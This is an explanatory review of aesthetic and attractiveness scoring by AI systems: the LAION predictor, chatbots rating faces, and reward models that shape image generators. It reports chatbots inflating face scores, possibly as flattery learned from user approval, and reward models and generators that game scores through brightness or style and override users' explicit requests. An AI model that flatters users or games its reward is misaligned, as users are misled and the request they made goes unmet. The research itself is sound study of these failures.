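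The third test avoids this problem, since WikiArt's 81,444 images are visual art, mostly from the 1850s to the 1950s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the images but 73% of those that scored at least 6.5. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Pablo Picasso's median score was 5.51, compared with 7.09 for Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets. Cortès and another cityscape painter, Antoine Blanchard, have fewer than 400 paintings in the dataset but account for about one in six of the works above 6.5.

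People who rate art online might produce a similar ranking. *From Concepts to Judgments* (Liu and Wagemans, 2026) cites a finding from LAPIS, a set of 11,723 rated artworks, that abstract works generally got lower scores than figurative ones. Most of the Caltech volunteers also preferred recognisable scenes. The predictor's ranking is therefore a plausible record of popular taste, but a poor guide to what Hume's good judges admire, since Picasso is more highly regarded than Cortès.

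Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. The WikiArt results fit that description, but Hokusai's prints are not photorealistic. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, describes a different bias. The LAION predictor gave excessively high scores to AI-generated pictures, casual snapshots and anime. The report gives few examples, but the result is believable because a third of the pictures in the training set were AI-generated. The predictor could be described as measuring how closely a picture resembles those that contest photographers and AI enthusiasts voted for. This is clumsier than "photorealism" but covers both findings.

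### How Schuhmann built it

An audit can show a bias without showing where it came from. Taylor and colleagues therefore also examined the public record of the predictor's development: LAION's announcement, the code, the training sets and their documentation, and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains the work. Search engines do not list the video, and the researchers found it only through LAION's public chat server.

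The process was informal. Schuhmann tried several designs and chose the simple one because it "worked best just from visual inspection". He included each training set once because that suited his "subjective taste". LAION-Logos had a one-sentence description, and Schuhmann had lost some of the code that prepared the data. He asked for volunteers to improve on his work, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

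The training also treated two kinds of score as the same quantity, a fault that the scores alone would not reveal. The Simulacra and LAION-Logos raters judged each picture by itself, while AVA's voters judged entries against a theme. AVA's creators had warned against reading scores without their context and had published the full spread of votes. Schuhmann's method used only the averages, so it discarded the spread that NIMA was designed to keep.

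Taylor and colleagues go further and say that the tool was "designed to the taste of one particular white, western, man". This overstates Schuhmann's role, because he chose between versions by eye but the weights came from other people's ratings. Those raters are probably the source of the bias towards realistic scenes, but proving this would require retraining the predictor without AVA, or with different raters, and repeating the museum test.

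### A filter that became a measure of quality

A defender of the predictor can reply that Schuhmann made it to pick pleasing training images, not to judge art, so giving low scores to Greek pots is not a serious fault. The documentation supports this defence. The Simulacra ratings were collected mainly to help filter pictures for image generators, and Schuhmann never presented the predictor as a judge of art.

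The reply is fair to Schuhmann, but people later used the predictor for far more than that purpose. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures the predictor had selected. Other developers used the predictor to choose pictures for private collections, and researchers began to use it to evaluate generated images, including marketing pictures and digital art for sale. One group of security researchers defined a generator's aesthetic quality as the percentage of its pictures that scored above 6.5. By that definition, a generator of excellent abstract paintings would probably have an aesthetic quality close to zero.

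The reply is weak even for the original purpose. A collection drawn from the whole web contains sculpture, abstract art and pictures of men, so filtering it means judging them too, and a generator has less chance to learn from what the filter removes. The people whose work passes the filter also lose out. More than half of the images that score 6.5 or more come from only 25 websites, including several where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, and LAION gathered the links without asking them.

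The predictor is also not especially good at its original task. Baidu asked people with backgrounds in fine art, design and photography to grade 1,000 images, selected in proportions meant to match the web. The LAION predictor's rank correlation with their grades was 0.29.

### Newer predictors

Most recent predictors adapt a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one, *ArtiMuse*, to critique a picture under eight headings, such as composition and originality, and to score it from 0 to 100. They also collected 10,000 images of design, painting, photography and AI-generated work, and had experts with 3 to more than 30 years' experience rate them. The table shows the rank correlation between ArtiMuse's scores and people's ratings, first after it learned to score from AVA alone and then after training on scores from each collection.

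| Test images | Scoring learned from AVA alone | Scoring learned from the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| AVA contest photographs | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PARA, other photographs | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| FLICKR-AES, photographs | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| TAD66K, photographs and paintings | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Expert-rated mixture | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The model predicts contest votes very well but is half as accurate on a mixture of pictures rated by experts. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because an earlier stage of training used written critiques of pictures from some of the same collections.

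Baidu retrained ArtiMuse on new ratings. Its raters saw two pictures at a time and chose the better one, because people's use of a ten-point scale drifts during a long session. Each picture was then compared with others that had a similar record of wins and losses, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, which gives a reliable ranking from fewer comparisons. The retrained model reached 0.74 on Baidu's 1,000 images, against 0.43 for the original. Part of that lead arises because Baidu set both the training ratings and the test. Its raters also had to pass an "aesthetic calibration test", which, like LiveBeauty's screening rule, may exclude people with unusual taste.

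Liu and Wagemans built an interpretable predictor of art ratings. They represented each artwork in LAPIS by 33 numbers, which measured its likeness to 26 styles and 7 genres, and predicted its rating as a weighted sum of them. Flower paintings had the highest weight and Minimalism the lowest. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual ratings, and adding the rest of the image's embedding raised that only to 0.82. A predictor can therefore score well on rated art largely by recognising what kind of picture it is given, which is of little use for comparing pictures of the same kind.

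### From photographs to other media

How well a predictor works on other media depends on how different they are from the one it was trained on. Lemarchand (2018), in *Computational Modelling of Human Aesthetic Preferences in the Visual Domain*, trained a classifier on AVA that sorted videos satisfactorily without further training. Videos are an easy case because each frame is a photograph. Sketches and oil paintings are also similar enough for some ability to transfer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a scorer trained on sketches reached a rank correlation of 0.69 on oil paintings, close to the 0.75 of one trained on oil paintings. A scorer trained on oil paintings reached 0.59 on sketches.

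Scorers do badly on images very different from those they were trained on. Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Beauty*, trained five scorers on AVA, and the best had a correlation of 0.76 with people's votes on new photographs. When they applied the scorers to images of three-dimensional scans of churches and city streets, the scorers no longer agreed about which parts of a building were beautiful. A scorer trained on paintings had almost no correlation with people's votes on AVA photographs. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) likewise reports that composition scores learned from paintings were hard to interpret on photographs.

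Kovalenko and colleagues also found that checking one model against another can mislead. On the building scans, NIMA and the scorer trained on paintings agreed almost perfectly, at about 0.98. Most of this agreement probably arises because both scored the same cut-out regions and both respond strongly to brightness and contrast. Nobody has yet collected people's ratings of these scans, so no one knows whether any of the scores match human taste.

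Individual taste is even harder to predict across fields. When Hayashi and colleagues trained models on a person's ratings in one field, such as art, and tested them on the same person's ratings in another, such as fashion, the average rank correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.15. Adjusting the models with unrated pictures from the new field raised it to 0.28. Even within art, *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) found that a predictor of one person's taste lost most of its advantage when transferred between abstract and figurative works.

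## Chatbots as judges of looks and art

The face scorers and aesthetic predictors described so far learned from ratings that developers collected for the purpose. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on multimodal models with much more general training, but anyone can upload a photograph to one of them and ask for a score out of ten.

### Where a chatbot's score comes from

Companies do not publish how they build commercial models, but research on open models shows the usual method. One part of the model learns from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures and their captions. Training adjusts the numbers that represent each picture until they resemble the numbers that represent its caption. If people often write "stunning" beside a certain kind of face, the numbers for such faces end up close to those for that word. A language model then takes the picture's numbers and the user's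 request and predicts the text that should come next, which is a score if the user asked for a rating. The model can do this without a panel of raters because the captions already contain many people's opinions.

Some evidence supports this account. CLIP had learned enough from captions to rank the LiveBeauty faces somewhat as the panel did, even before Li and colleagues trained it on ratings. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024), models trained on the largest collection of captioned images gave more human-like first impressions of faces on most traits than OpenAI's models did. But the opinions come from a particular part of the world. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues point out in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) that English-language pages, stock photographs and celebrities dominate the web.

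The score varies between runs because the model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the chatbot draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives 60% to "4", 30% to "5" and 10% to "3", most users will see a 4, but some will see a 5 for the same photograph. Averaged over many runs, the score would be 4.2.

These probabilities depend on the wording of the prompt. They may also depend on the order of the options, so careful researchers try every order and average the results. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which tested models as judges of short stories, asked which story was "better" because asking which was more "creative" had failed in a pilot. Several of the models Grandas and colleagues tested refused to rate faces until the researchers added an instruction describing the task as rating on "standard psychological scales".

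### Four chatbots and 2,513 people

Santiago Grandas and four colleagues compared how people judge faces with how GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 do. All five researchers work for QOVES, a company that sells personalised beauty advice and paid for the study, and Grandas owns shares in it. A finding that ordinary chatbots misjudge faces suits such a company. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, used a public set of faces and ratings, and released their analysis code, so others can check the result.

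The set contains 102 photographs of people with neutral expressions facing the camera, about two thirds of them white. In an earlier project, 2,513 people had rated each face from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). The raters' average age was 27, and 62% were women. The researchers sent each model one face at a time, with no memory of the others, and asked it to rate the face on the same scale.

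A pilot of 20 to 30 trials per model tested how many times to repeat the question. Single runs had a reliability of 0.79 for Claude and GPT, 0.70 for Gemini and 0.32 for Grok. By the formula for panels of raters, reaching a reliability of 0.95 required averaging 6 runs each from Claude and GPT, 9 from Gemini and 41 from Grok. Chance therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in Grok's single-run scores. Claude refused 10 of the 6,324 requests in the main study, all concerning the same three faces.

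| Measure | Claude, GPT and Gemini | Grok | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score given | 4.41 to 4.69 | 5.21 | 3.02 |
| Rank correlation with the average of the human raters | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Rank correlation with another individual rater | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Absolute agreement with another individual rater | at most 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Three of the four models matched the crowd's ranking of the faces more closely than a typical person would. The comparison favours the models, because averaging several runs removes noise from their scores, while each person rated a face only once. If two people's rankings correlate at 0.35, the average of three people's rankings should correlate with the crowd's at about 0.79. Each of the three better models therefore predicts the crowd's ranking about as well as the average of two to three randomly chosen people.

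The models' scores matched people's much less closely than their rankings did. All four models scored faces higher than people did and used less of the scale. No model gave a face a 1, and only Grok gave a 7.

### The intraclass correlation

The last row of the table uses the intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one judge scores higher than another. In the version that Grandas and colleagues used,

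ICC = F / (F + J + E)

where F is the variance due to real differences between faces, J the variance due to some judges scoring higher overall, and E the disagreement that remains. It equals 1 only if the judges give identical scores. Suppose that a person and two models rate four faces:

| Judge | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | r with the person | ICC with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
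| Person | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Model A, two points too high | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Model B, too high and too narrow | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1 | 0.35 |

For model A, F is 3.33, J is 2 and E is 0, so the ICC is 3.33/5.33, or 0.63. Model B also puts the faces in the right order, but it barely separates them, which reduces F to 1.0 and raises E to 0.82. With J at 1.08, the ICC falls to 0.35. The real models have both of model B's faults, along with ordinary disagreement about the order. Their ICC with individual people ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 or 0.19 (the preprint gives both figures for the upper end).

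The intraclass correlation (ICC) between pairs of models ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. Pairs among Claude, GPT and Gemini scored at least 0.67, and the low values all involved Grok. A woman who uploads her photograph to three chatbots may therefore get three similar scores and take them as confirmation, when all three are too high. The models might agree because their training data from the web overlaps, but the companies do not disclose enough to tell.

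### Does politeness explain the high scores?

Developers adjust a chatbot after its main training by rewarding answers that people approve of. Grandas and colleagues suggest that this could teach a model to flatter, since few users would reward a chatbot for calling them ugly. They cite similar behaviour elsewhere. In a study by Thelwall, for example, a model never gave any research paper the lowest score. They also suggest that a safety filter could discourage low scores, but nobody has shown that commercial filters act on ratings of faces.

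Politeness does not explain why three of the models avoided giving a 7, and uniform flattery would not change the gaps between groups. People rated men's faces 0.65 points below women's, but the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points below. All four models also rated Black faces higher, relative to white ones, than people did, though the set has only about 13 Black faces. The models marked faces down for age about as much as people did. Grandas and colleagues speculate that training suppresses differences by sex and ethnicity because they are socially sensitive, but not differences by age.

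The models' ratings may also reflect a different "average". Web pictures include many badly lit snapshots, so a model might rate a well-lit studio portrait above average. The human raters' standard is odd too. The scale runs from much less to much more attractive than average, so taken literally, an ordinary face should get about 4. People gave these faces 3.02, about a point lower, while GPT was 0.41 above 4. Chatbots overrate faces compared with people's ratings, but people's ratings were further from 4 than those of GPT, Claude or Gemini.

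The most direct test would compare one model's scores before and after the later training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* shows how to do this for stories. Early versions of a model cannot follow instructions, so instead of asking for an answer, the researchers read the probability that each version gave to choosing one story over another. The later training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely changed their preference for predictable writing. Researchers could show an open multimodal model the London faces at each stage and read its probabilities for the numbers 1 to 7. If the average rose from about 3 to about 4.5 during the later training, politeness would be the likely cause.

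A simpler test is to ask the chatbot what average score 2,500 strangers would give the face. An answer lower than the chatbot's own rating would suggest that the model had the information and withheld it. Researchers could also ask it to rate chairs or houses, since low ratings of these offend nobody. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), simple predictors trained on models' internal activity agreed with experts about the fluency of summaries, although the models' stated scores did not. This method could not show why a chatbot's average rating of faces is high, because a predictor trained on human ratings would learn the human average from them.

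### Good looks and good character

A person's looks also affect how chatbots judge their character. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open multimodal models on photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less so. For each face, the models chose between two descriptions, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", and the researchers asked every question three times in each of four orders.

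Across 33 pairs of a good and a bad trait, the filter significantly changed the answers 92.6% of the time on average, nearly always in favour of the filtered face. That percentage counts tiny effects along with large ones. The table shows the size of some of them, as the share of answers that chose the good trait without the filter and then with it.

| Good trait (alternative) | Gemma 3 | Phi 3.5 | DeepSeek |
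|---|---|---|---|
| Professional (amateur) | 0.10 → 0.54 | 0.25 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
| Confident (insecure) | 0.39 → 0.69 | 0.43 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| Trustworthy (untrustworthy) | 0.48 → 0.79 | 0.46 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Honest (sleazy) | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.84 → 0.82 |

The filter changed judgements of "professional" far more than judgements of "honest". This may be partly because a retouched portrait looks like the work of a professional photographer. Filters also make people look younger. Even so, a recruiter who asked Gemma about an applicant would get a very different answer depending on whether the applicant had used the filter. In all seven models, attractiveness affected answers about women more than answers about men.

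The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker. *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs* (Kramer, 2025) reports that ChatGPT also judged more attractive faces to be more confident, intelligent and sociable. According to *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), ChatGPT picked the more attractive of two faces for at least one of those three traits in 92.5% of comparisons, but choosing at random for each trait would do so in 87.5%.

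The association also appears in pictures that models make. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "intelligent Asian woman" and "unattractive white man". They represented each face as numbers and tested whether "attractive" faces correlated more with faces generated from good traits than with those from bad ones. The "attractive" faces did, but the difference was small, from 0.013 for white women to 0.084 for Asian women in the older version.

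### Experts, lay readers and models

Language models' judgements of writing often match those of ordinary readers and differ from those of experts. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) collected five-sentence stories from about 60 people and 60 models. Two graduate students with creative writing experience, 96 lay readers and three language models then rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5.

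| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The models preferred machine-written stories more strongly than the lay readers did. Both groups gave higher scores to stories with a greater variety of words and lower scores to stories that differed more from the rest, whereas the experts rewarded that difference. The experts also correctly guessed 94% of the time whether a person or a machine had written a story, so some of their low marks may reflect a general dislike of machine writing.

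A later experiment suggests that experts object to chatbots' usual style more than to machine writing itself. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers compare passages imitating famous authors, without knowing who wrote them. The experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models had worked from instructions and examples, but preferred the machine's passage 62% of the time after the researchers trained models on an author's complete works. Lay readers preferred the machine's passage in both cases, often because it was easier to follow, while the experts discussed voice and imagery.

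Readers in the crowd often disagree about which writing is good. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), agreement about writing quality among 516 college-educated readers was barely above chance, at 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained writers reached 0.41. Models that share the crowd's leaning towards machine prose can still be poor at predicting people's choices. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models picked the text that people preferred only 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

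The clearest recent conflict between chatbots and expert judges concerns academic writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen model rated them 310 on a chess-style scale, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. A gap that large implies the model would almost never rank the human-written review higher. The same model agreed moderately with experts (a correlation of 0.55) about whether a review covered the expected papers, which is easier to check than the quality of its argument.

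Models sometimes agree with the experts instead. On the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries, the two models in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* agreed with experts more than paid online raters did. But models can also miss breaches of explicit rules. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), two scholars of classical Chinese poetry marked down one model's Tang-style poems for faults of metre, but the language models acting as judges did not penalise those faults. Sibley's argument that taste has no rules cannot excuse this failure, because metre does have rules.

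There is less evidence on visual art, and it is more about criticism than about the pictures themselves. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), language models saw a photograph and two critiques of it, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the more useful critique. Except for critiques by the strongest models, whether the person's or the model's critique won depended on which model judged them, so a developer could reverse the result by changing the judge.

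## Taste scores in the training of image generators

Taste scores used in training can affect every picture an image generator makes afterwards. An image generator is a model that turns a written prompt into a picture, usually by starting from random noise and changing it step by step until it fits the prompt. Developers can filter the training pictures with an aesthetic predictor. They can also score the generator's own pictures with a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people prefer, and train the generator to score higher.

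### Filtering the training pictures

Filtering changes the mix of pictures a generator learns from. WikiArt has about six Impressionist paintings for every Cubist one. When Taylor and colleagues tested the LAION predictor, 646 of the 13,060 Impressionist paintings reached the usual threshold of 6.5, but only 12 of the 2,235 Cubist ones did. A generator trained on the paintings that passed would get about 54 Impressionist pictures for every Cubist one.

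Companies now say little about their training data, so it is hard to tell how much such filters affect today's generators. Doh and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on filtered parts of LAION-5B. Stability AI has not published the training data for version 3.5, but its documentation mentions "aesthetic ranking systems" as well as software that removes explicit pictures and duplicates.

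Filtering can only select from existing pictures, and training a generator to imitate the selected pictures does not particularly push it to score higher than they do. Training with a reward model keeps adjusting the generator to raise its score for as long as the score can rise.

### From votes to a reward

Reward models usually learn from pairs. People see two pictures made from the same prompt and choose one. The model gives each picture a score, r, and the standard formula, set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), turns two scores into the chance that a person prefers picture A to picture B:

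P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In the example, a vote for A widens the gap slightly, because the model already gave A a 73% chance. A vote for B narrows the gap, with an adjustment about 2.7 times as large (0.73 against 0.27).

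The probabilities depend only on the difference between two pictures' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every picture made from one prompt would not change them. The votes therefore show how two pictures of a castle compare, but not how a picture of a castle compares with a picture of a dog.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes a choice depends only on the quality of each picture, not on how the two interact. The formula cannot represent a voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Like a mean rating, it gives each picture a single score that hides disagreement between voters.

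Developers ask for these votes in different ways. PickScore's raters chose the picture they "personally prefer". ImageReward's raters ranked pictures by how well they matched the prompt, how realistic they were and whether they were harmless. The instructions for HPS (Human Preference Score) combined personal taste with image quality and fit to the prompt.

A trained reward model can steer a generator at several stages. Fine-tuning changes the generator so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. A developer can also generate many pictures and keep the best-scoring one. A third method, ReNO, alters the generator's starting noise without changing the generator. It makes a picture, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, applies that change and repeats.

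Preference training is now common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of all 18 open generators on a leaderboard run by Arena, a website where users choose between two generators' pictures. Ten had gone through some form of preference training, three had not, and the documentation was unclear for the other five.

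### Why the outputs become alike

If 60% of voters prefer a glossy portrait to a grainy one for the same prompt, the formula scores the glossy portrait about 0.4 higher. This difference summarises the votes accurately, but a generator trained to maximise the score will move everyone's portraits towards gloss, including those of the 40% who would have chosen grain. Developers can limit this drift by stopping training early or penalising large changes to the generator, but the portraits will still move towards gloss.

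Some developers remove disagreement between raters before training starts. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of HPSv3, a recent version of HPS, selected their data. Raters, about 89% of whom were aged 18 to 40, had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time. The developers then trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%, so a pair that split people 60 to 40 would have had little chance of being included. Like LiveBeauty's screening rule, this selection can treat a minority taste as a mistake.

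Outputs also drift because a reward model only approximates people's preferences. It is most accurate on pictures like those people voted on, and a generator trained for higher scores will end up producing pictures that the reward model overrates. According to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), generators may raise their scores through brightness, contrast, saturation or a fashionable style while ignoring the prompt.

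More votes don't solve this. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, covering more than 100 generators (*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, 2026). When they trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on that model's score alone, the score kept rising while picture quality soon levelled off and then fell. The pictures also drifted towards photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon.

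Preference training can still produce pictures that people usually like better. After Ban and colleagues added checks that each picture followed its prompt and avoided known tricks, their version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's chess-style rating scale. A gap of that size means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original, so many votes would still go to the original.

### Requests for ugly pictures

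Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a user asks for an unattractive picture. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as bad lighting, clashing colours or blur. Image generators made one picture from each version of the caption. Reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, so the deliberately ugly picture should normally have scored higher.

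In a second test, the researchers generated a happy scene and edited it to show anger, fear or sadness, changing as little else as possible. The reward models had to pick the edited picture when the prompt described the negative emotion. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. BLIP, which matches pictures with text and has had no preference training, shows how hard the tests were.

| Model | Deliberately ugly picture | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
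|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| BLIP | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so HPSv3 did worse than chance on every test. BLIP's results show that a model can match these prompts to pictures, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. HPSv3's aesthetic preferences outweighed the user's instruction. PickScore did much better on the ugly pictures, at 85%, so the problem varies between reward models.

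The same conflict appeared in generators. Guo and colleagues tested DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and a measure of fit to the prompt. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the ugly prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the ordinary prompt. DanceFlux also followed requests for happy faces better than standard Flux did, but followed requests for angry, fearful and sad faces less well.

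Their evidence on real art is more mixed. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI pictures score 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, below most modern generators. But these scores came from different prompts, and the votes on pairs of images used to train HPSv3 do not determine how scores compare across prompts. A test on 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain avoids that problem. For each photograph, a generator made a clean version without the effect, and HPSv3 scored both against a caption that asked for the effect. The clean version scored 5.9 points higher on average, though part of that gap may reflect a general advantage for generated pictures over photographs.

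Developers can reasonably argue that a default should please most users. Guo and colleagues accept that people have average preferences in a statistical sense, but they object to a generator that overrides an explicit request. They point out that Google's Nano Banana can produce both polished and deliberately ugly pictures. Their objection seems right, because the developer has to choose a style when a user asks only for "a street at night", but not when the user asks for a blurred and badly lit street.

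### Faces under a reward model

Mannering and colleagues traced one such preference from the voters to the generators. They asked 47 people to rank the faces in sets of four, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated. Half were in fact photographs of real people, so the researchers could compare the rankings of two real photographs, which should hardly differ in quality. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image. This happened even when the instructions asked about image quality, though the effect was stronger when they asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness only after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

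Reward models showed the same pattern. The researchers used software to strengthen or weaken each of CelebA's 40 attributes in 100 faces and recorded how the scores changed. For four of the five reward models, "Attractive" correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. For ImageReward, whose raters were least encouraged to follow personal taste, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. The editing could have changed other things, such as image quality, but HPSv3's scores also correlated at 0.35 with human ratings of attractiveness on real photographs.

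The researchers then asked a generator called PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the results with ReNO, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. A network trained to recognise attractive faces gave the original pictures an average score of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose to 0.87 after 20 steps. The reward also rose, although the pictures were now the opposite of what the researchers had asked for.

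In another 300 pictures, made with prompts for attractive, unattractive or unspecified faces, 61 people changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly everyone whose apparent age changed became younger. The network's attractiveness scores may exaggerate the effect, because the network learned partly from CelebA, whose labellers called women attractive far more often than men.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same method to study ethnicity. They looked for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt was only "a photo of a doctor". They then raised the reward and checked whether the person's apparent ethnicity changed. With HPS, 89.2% of the people who had not appeared white at first appeared white at the end. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, which has had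 no preference training. People who appeared white at first nearly always still did at the end.

Random disturbance is a poor explanation, because people who were not white mostly kept their apparent ethnicity when the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it. HPS and ImageReward also ranked white people highest in sets of closely matched pictures, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men, whereas HPSv2.1 had mostly turned men into women in Mannering and colleagues' experiment. PickScore added sexual content, raising the share of pictures that a filter flagged as unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

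### An audit of 27 generators

In these experiments, researchers strengthened one reward and observed the effect. Alvero and colleagues instead tested 27 finished generators, released between 2022 and 2026 by companies including OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI. Their prompts never mentioned beauty and asked for a person of a given ethnicity or nationality, sex and occupation, such as a Nigerian female pharmacist, facing the camera. Five pictures for each combination of 14 ethnicities or nationalities, two sexes and eight occupations gave 1,120 pictures per generator. Prompts that left out one of these details brought the total to 51,300 faces across all 27 generators.

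The 550 American raters gave the photographs of real people an average score of 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. Faces from each of the 23 generators with at least ten rated faces averaged significantly higher, by 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) to 2.06 points (OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5). The result held for men's and women's faces and within each of six broad ethnic groups.

How far generated faces outscore photographs depends partly on which photographs are used for comparison. On the scorer trained on SCUT-FBP5500, generated faces scored 1.37 standard deviations above the everyday photographs in FairFace, but only 0.06 above those in MEBeauty. The generators make faces that are more attractive than ordinary snapshots, but perhaps not more so than a well-chosen set of portraits.

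The three face scorers used in the audit gave a different result for recent generators. The table compares the scorers' average gap between generated and photographed faces with the gap in the human ratings.

| Generator | Gap on the scorers (standard deviations) | Gap in human ratings (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
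| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

Judged by the scorers alone, Midjourney's faces were becoming ordinary, but people found them more attractive than before. The increase in human ratings from v7 to v8 is too small to be certain, since only 20 faces from v7 had ratings, but the increase from v6 to v8 is clear. A company could therefore report a falling score as progress towards ordinary faces when its users would notice none. The scorers agree only moderately with these raters, so they are a poor tool for comparing new generators with old ones.

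The scorers are more useful where they agree, and they agreed in ranking Nigerian faces last, with Black and Ethiopian faces just above them. Part of this could be the scorers' own bias, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs. On the SCUT-FBP5500 scorer, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 in photographs and 0.61 in generated faces. On the MEBeauty scorer, it was 0.38 in photographs and 0.74 in generated faces. A constant bias in the scorers would have produced equal gaps, so the generators seem to have added to the difference. On those two scorers, at least 77% of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for apparent age, skin lightness, weight, blur and 38 other attributes.

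The audit cannot show whether filters or reward models caused any of this, because each new generator differs from the last in its data, design and preference training at once. According to Mannering and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is one of the three open generators that had no preference training, yet people rated its faces 1.19 points above the photographs. Generated faces might be rated higher even without a taste score, because a model that learns what a typical face looks like may produce faces close to the average, which people tend to like.

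The attractiveness scores of the generated faces varied more than those of the photographs, with 1.5 times the variance on one scorer and 2.8 times on another. Some of the extra variance comes from mixing faces from 27 generators, so faces from any one generator could still have similar scores.

### Women's faces in a newer generator

Doh and colleagues also looked for sameness in the faces made by the two versions of Stable Diffusion they had tested. They compared faces from prompts without any adjective, such as "Asian woman", with faces from prompts for attractive and unattractive people. In version 2.1, faces from plain prompts tended to be closer to the unattractive ones. In version 3.5, women's faces from plain prompts were closer to the attractive ones by one measure, but men's were not. Faces from version 3.5 also looked younger, and "unhappy" women looked older and less groomed as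 well as sad. Doh and colleagues connect this to stricter selection of training pictures, which is plausible, but the two versions also differ in design and size.

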